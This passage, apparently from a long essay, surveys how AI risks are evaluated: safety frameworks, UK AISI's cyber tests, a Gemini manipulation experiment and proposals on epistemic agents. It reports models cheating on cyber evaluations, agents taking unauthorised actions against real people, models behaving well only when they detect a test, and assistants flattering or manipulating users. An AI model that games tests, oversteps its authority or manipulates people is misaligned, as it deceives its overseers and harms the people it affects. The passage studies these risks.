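Changes in society are also hard to attribute to AI. If trust in the news falls after people start using chatbots, the cause may be politics or social media. Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, in which people's access to a technology differs for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In one study they cite, researchers compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Such a comparison can show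 that the technology had an effect, but it is harder to make when most people have access to several similar systems. It also may not identify which developer should make changes or what those changes should be.

Weidinger and colleagues want governments and other outsiders to lead the systemic studies, but they note that application developers may hold the data on how people use a system. This is another weakness in the proposed division of labour, because unless companies share those data, the outsiders studying society will lack some of the best evidence.

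### Testing in 2026

Companies have since built much of their safety policy around dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies for their most advanced models. Every policy reviewed in the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities require stronger precautions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, follows the same pattern. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) describes this as covering models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. In April 2026 Google added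 lower "tracked" levels in some areas, so that assessment and precautions begin before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

A manipulation threshold adds consideration of the audience to a policy about extreme risk. This moves the policy closer to Marchal's approach, but the trigger for action is still passing a capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) also says its assessments include an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues had argued that such judgements need a legitimate process, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

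Governments now also run capability tests. The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the institute's hardest simulated computer network to date. AISI gave the network stronger security than an earlier simulated network and did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

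As recently as April, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, writes that experts spent five months building the new simulation and expected it to last for some time.

The result is strong evidence of capability. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. An attack on a hardened network with no planned route is close to that definition.

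AISI's cyber test is weaker evidence of how much harm will follow than of what the models can do. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. To estimate the harm, evaluators would also need to know how well the safeguards hold against a determined user and how quickly real organisations detect an intruder. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, without waiting for those answers. That advice is sensible when attackers need so little time and money, and a capability test can justify action before anyone has measured the effects on society.

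Capability tests have also become harder to run and interpret. AISI reported on its blog in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that models score higher when testers allow more computing power. In another case, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that evaluations could themselves cause harm.

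AISI's work extends beyond the capability layer. It has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and piloted research on how AI affects productivity at work.

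## AI assistants and agents that shape what people believe

Marchal addressed persuasion by chatbots in April 2024, in the book-length report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). Marchal is the first of six authors on its misinformation chapter. The report defines an advanced assistant as an AI agent that people instruct in ordinary language and that plans and carries out sequences of actions for them.

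The chapter predicts that assistants will spread false beliefs in several ways. People more readily believe friends and family, and an assistant that feels like a friend could win similar trust while making things up. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, so an assistant may learn to tell users what they already think, which makes mistaken users harder to correct. Large amounts of plausible but poor AI-written text could make reliable sources harder to find. A propagandist who gained control of an assistant could also nudge its users' beliefs over many conversations. Repetition makes a false claim more believable, and outsiders would struggle to detect a campaign that consists of private conversations, each different.

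These are forecasts, and the evidence for them is uneven. The authors cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which language models produced persuasive misinformation in 78 of 100 attempts. The test shows what the models can write, but the authors concede that research has not settled whether online misinformation shapes political beliefs.

An assistant could also reduce false belief, a possibility the chapter covers mainly when discussing remedies. Developers could make assistants cite their sources, warn users when reliable information on a topic is scarce, and prompt them to think critically. They could also limit personalisation or stop assistants from expressing political opinions. Governments and companies could restrict the use of assistants in political campaigns, require labels on AI-generated content and pay for public education.

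The authors point out weaknesses in several of these remedies. A capable model might cite sources that people find persuasive rather than the most accurate ones. OpenAI's detection tool recognised only 26% of AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Restrictions on campaigning would cover some of the undisclosed political uses in the misuse taxonomy, but critics say similar bans on political advertising favour incumbents, who already have money and attention.

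Marchal also co-wrote the report's chapter on evaluation, which applies the three layers of testing to assistants. She and her co-authors found that adequate tests for manipulation were "limited or missing altogether", partly because manipulation is hard to define in measurable terms.

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

To measure manipulation, researchers first have to separate it from honest persuasion. That same month, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Marchal is one of the paper's 20 authors.

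They define rational persuasion as influencing people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, or instilling a false belief, is one form of manipulation. A model can also manipulate with true statements, for instance by omitting the most important facts. While at Oxford, Marchal had seen something similar in state-backed news outlets, whose reports were mostly factual but slanted.

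Rational persuasion can do harm. Someone might give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues call the resulting harm an outcome harm. Manipulation can lead to outcome harms too, but it also causes what they call process harm, because it interferes with a person's judgement regardless of what the person then does.

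The authors concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the individual. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can look for manipulative techniques in a model's output without knowing who will read it. The authors also expect less manipulation to lead to fewer bad outcomes, since people make worse choices when their judgement is impaired.

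They group the techniques into six mechanisms and rank them by the risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as threats and gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), rank highest. Humanlike features, rapport and the way a model arranges a person's choices rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting an honest argument to the listener does not impair their judgement, although it can make a dishonest argument more effective.

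This ranking is in tension with the misinformation chapter, which argues for limiting personalisation. The two probably differ because the chapter deals with effects that build up over time. An assistant that always agreed with its user could entrench the user's views without writing a single manipulative sentence, so a search for manipulative techniques would miss the effect.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client's body in the same conversation.

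### Testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people

Two of the same researchers later led or joined a large test of these ideas, without Marchal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It also gives the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with that model.

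Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements, and recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had told it to push them towards one side. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining third, the control group, read cards whose arguments also favoured one side.

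Everyone then gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the participant had crossed the midpoint to the favoured side, and as strengthened if someone neutral or already on that side had moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could also act on their view by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up or investing bonus money.

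The results are odds ratios, which compare each group that talked to Gemini with the control group. Under explicit steering in the finance studies, 316 people strengthened their belief and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. In the control group, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and where the 95% confidence interval in brackets includes 1, the data do not show a clear effect.

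| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief strengthened | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Belief flipped | Non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
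| Signed petition or sought advice | Explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Committed money | Non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Gemini changed beliefs more than behaviour, and its effects were largest in finance. But the ratio of 4.76 for strengthened beliefs in finance is due as much to the weak effect of the cards shown to the control group as to the model's persuasiveness. Only 17% of the finance control group strengthened their belief, compared with 47% in public policy and 58% in health. Under explicit steering, the share was lower in finance (49%) than in public policy (56%) or health (59%). Finance still had the most flipped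 beliefs, at 65% under explicit steering.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference between topics. They also suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it less engaging, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic.

Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act on their view, even though fewer of them had come to hold it more strongly. A developer who tested only Americans, or asked only about beliefs, would have missed this difference in what people did.

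### More manipulation did not mean more persuasion

The researchers also measured how often Gemini used manipulative techniques, or its propensity to manipulate. A second AI model checked the public policy conversations for eight such techniques, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

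Instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate but made little difference to efficacy, meaning how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. In public policy, 56% of eligible participants strengthened their belief under explicit steering and 55% under non-explicit steering. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. In finance and health, however, explicit steering worked better on some measures of belief.

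People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. These results are also correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

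Propensity and efficacy did not rise together, which matters because propensity is much easier to measure before release. If they had, developers could have counted manipulative techniques in transcripts and skipped most of the experiments with people. Training a model to use fewer of these techniques would reduce process harm, but developers could not assume that it also made the model less able to change minds. El-Sayed and colleagues hoped that less manipulation would prevent many bad outcomes, but this remains unproven.

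The efficacy measure, however, includes people whom Gemini persuaded with honest arguments, so the experiment cannot show how many changed their minds because of manipulation. Good arguments may account for most of the persuasion in both groups. The researchers also tested only one model, so the experiment does not show whether models that manipulate more often are more effective.

The propensity figures are also rough. The AI judge classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. They attributed the rise to differences in how real and simulated people converse, although they could also prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real person was involved. Either way, a developer who relied on simulated users would have got a very different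 estimate.

A paid online experiment also leaves out much of what makes manipulation dangerous. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and nobody could lose savings or damage their health. Participants in the policy studies could not leave the browser window to check the model's claims, which removed an ordinary defence. They were also paid to keep talking, whereas a user at home can close the chat. The researchers asked for final views right after the conversation, so the results do not show whether the changes lasted. They did not study voice, companion chatbots or attempts to exploit vulnerable people, and they say that experiments on individuals only partly address the manipulation of whole groups.

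### Agents that gather and publish knowledge

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, which appeared the same month, is about those wider effects. Marchal and colleagues consider a future in which AI agents gather, judge and publish much of what people know, often drawing on one another's work. The paper is an argument about how such agents ought to behave and contains no experiment.

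The paper defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue goals related to knowledge "without sustained human input" and that actively shapes the information around it. An agent that followed the news, decided what was important and published its own reports would qualify, as would one that reorganised an archive and so changed which records people could easily find.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be epistemic agents. In the narrow sense, epistemic agency means reflecting on and revising one's own beliefs, and some scholars say that AI systems cannot have justified beliefs or intend to communicate as people do. In a broader sense, it also includes changing what other people know or how they weigh evidence. Marchal and colleagues use the broader sense and leave the dispute about beliefs open. They argue that what matters for ethics and safety is the effect agents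 have.

This is a good reason to study the harm such agents could do, since a false report misleads readers whatever its author believes. It is a less convincing reason to trust the agents. The authors say that an agent that reliably behaves honestly does the job of an honest person, whatever its internal states. But as Shevlane and colleagues warned, a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

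An agent that solves problems before its user has fully put them into words could weaken the user's reasoning and curiosity. Across society, agents could create a false consensus. One agent might find a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse and report it as news, which other agents would then repeat until it seemed to have many independent sources. Agents that learned from similar data could also lead people to frame questions and weigh evidence in the same way.

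Marchal and colleagues also see benefits. An agent could point out errors in a politician's speech, help a patient question a doctor's advice, or argue the minority view in a team that agrees too easily.

To be trustworthy, they argue, an agent needs three properties:

- **Competence.** It should distinguish fact from inference, opinion and speculation, keep its knowledge up to date and judge whether other agents are reliable. The authors want agreed standards for each field before wide use.
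- **Falsifiability.** It should show how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would prove it wrong, so that others can check it.
- **Virtuous behaviour.** It should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views when the evidence changes.

Falsifiability may be the hardest to achieve. The reasoning that current models display is often plausible but does not match how they reached the answer. The authors hope that research into models' internal workings will eventually let auditors check whether the two match, but acknowledge that this approach may not work on the largest models. Even accurate explanations can backfire, since some users trust a system more just because it offers one.

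They also want agents to serve people's long-term interest in understanding. An agent might ask a student what they think of an essay's structure before offering to write it. Some users would find this annoying or paternalistic, and companies that profit from keeping users have a reason to avoid it. One proposal is a market in which people choose between agents with different, clearly labelled approaches.

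### Provenance and knowledge sanctuaries

Marchal and colleagues argue that well-behaved agents are not enough without institutions and technical systems around them. Watermarks mainly show whether AI made a piece of content, which reveals little about its reliability. They propose that agents carry secure credentials identifying their owner, model version and main training data. Signed records would show who made each item, with what technology and on whose authority. Agents would also log their exchanges, so that a third agent could examine the records if two disagreed.

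They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them as a reference for people and AI systems, so that fact-checkers would have something to rely on if AI-written errors spread through other sources. But someone would have to decide what belongs in a sanctuary, and the authors note that standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures. They favour public participation in setting such standards but don't explain how it would settle a serious disagreement.

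The authors acknowledge that the provenance system would work poorly if major developers refused to join, that governments or companies could use its records for surveillance, and that people could cast doubt on genuine content because it lacked a label. Even a complete record would show only where a claim came from, not whether it was true.

There is also no good way yet to tell whether any of these measures would work. The authors suggest following users over time, or simulating a social network to see whether its agents notice and correct an attempt to erase evidence of a historical event. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure the health of a society's shared knowledge, and that a loss of skills may take years to show up, by which time the technology will have changed.
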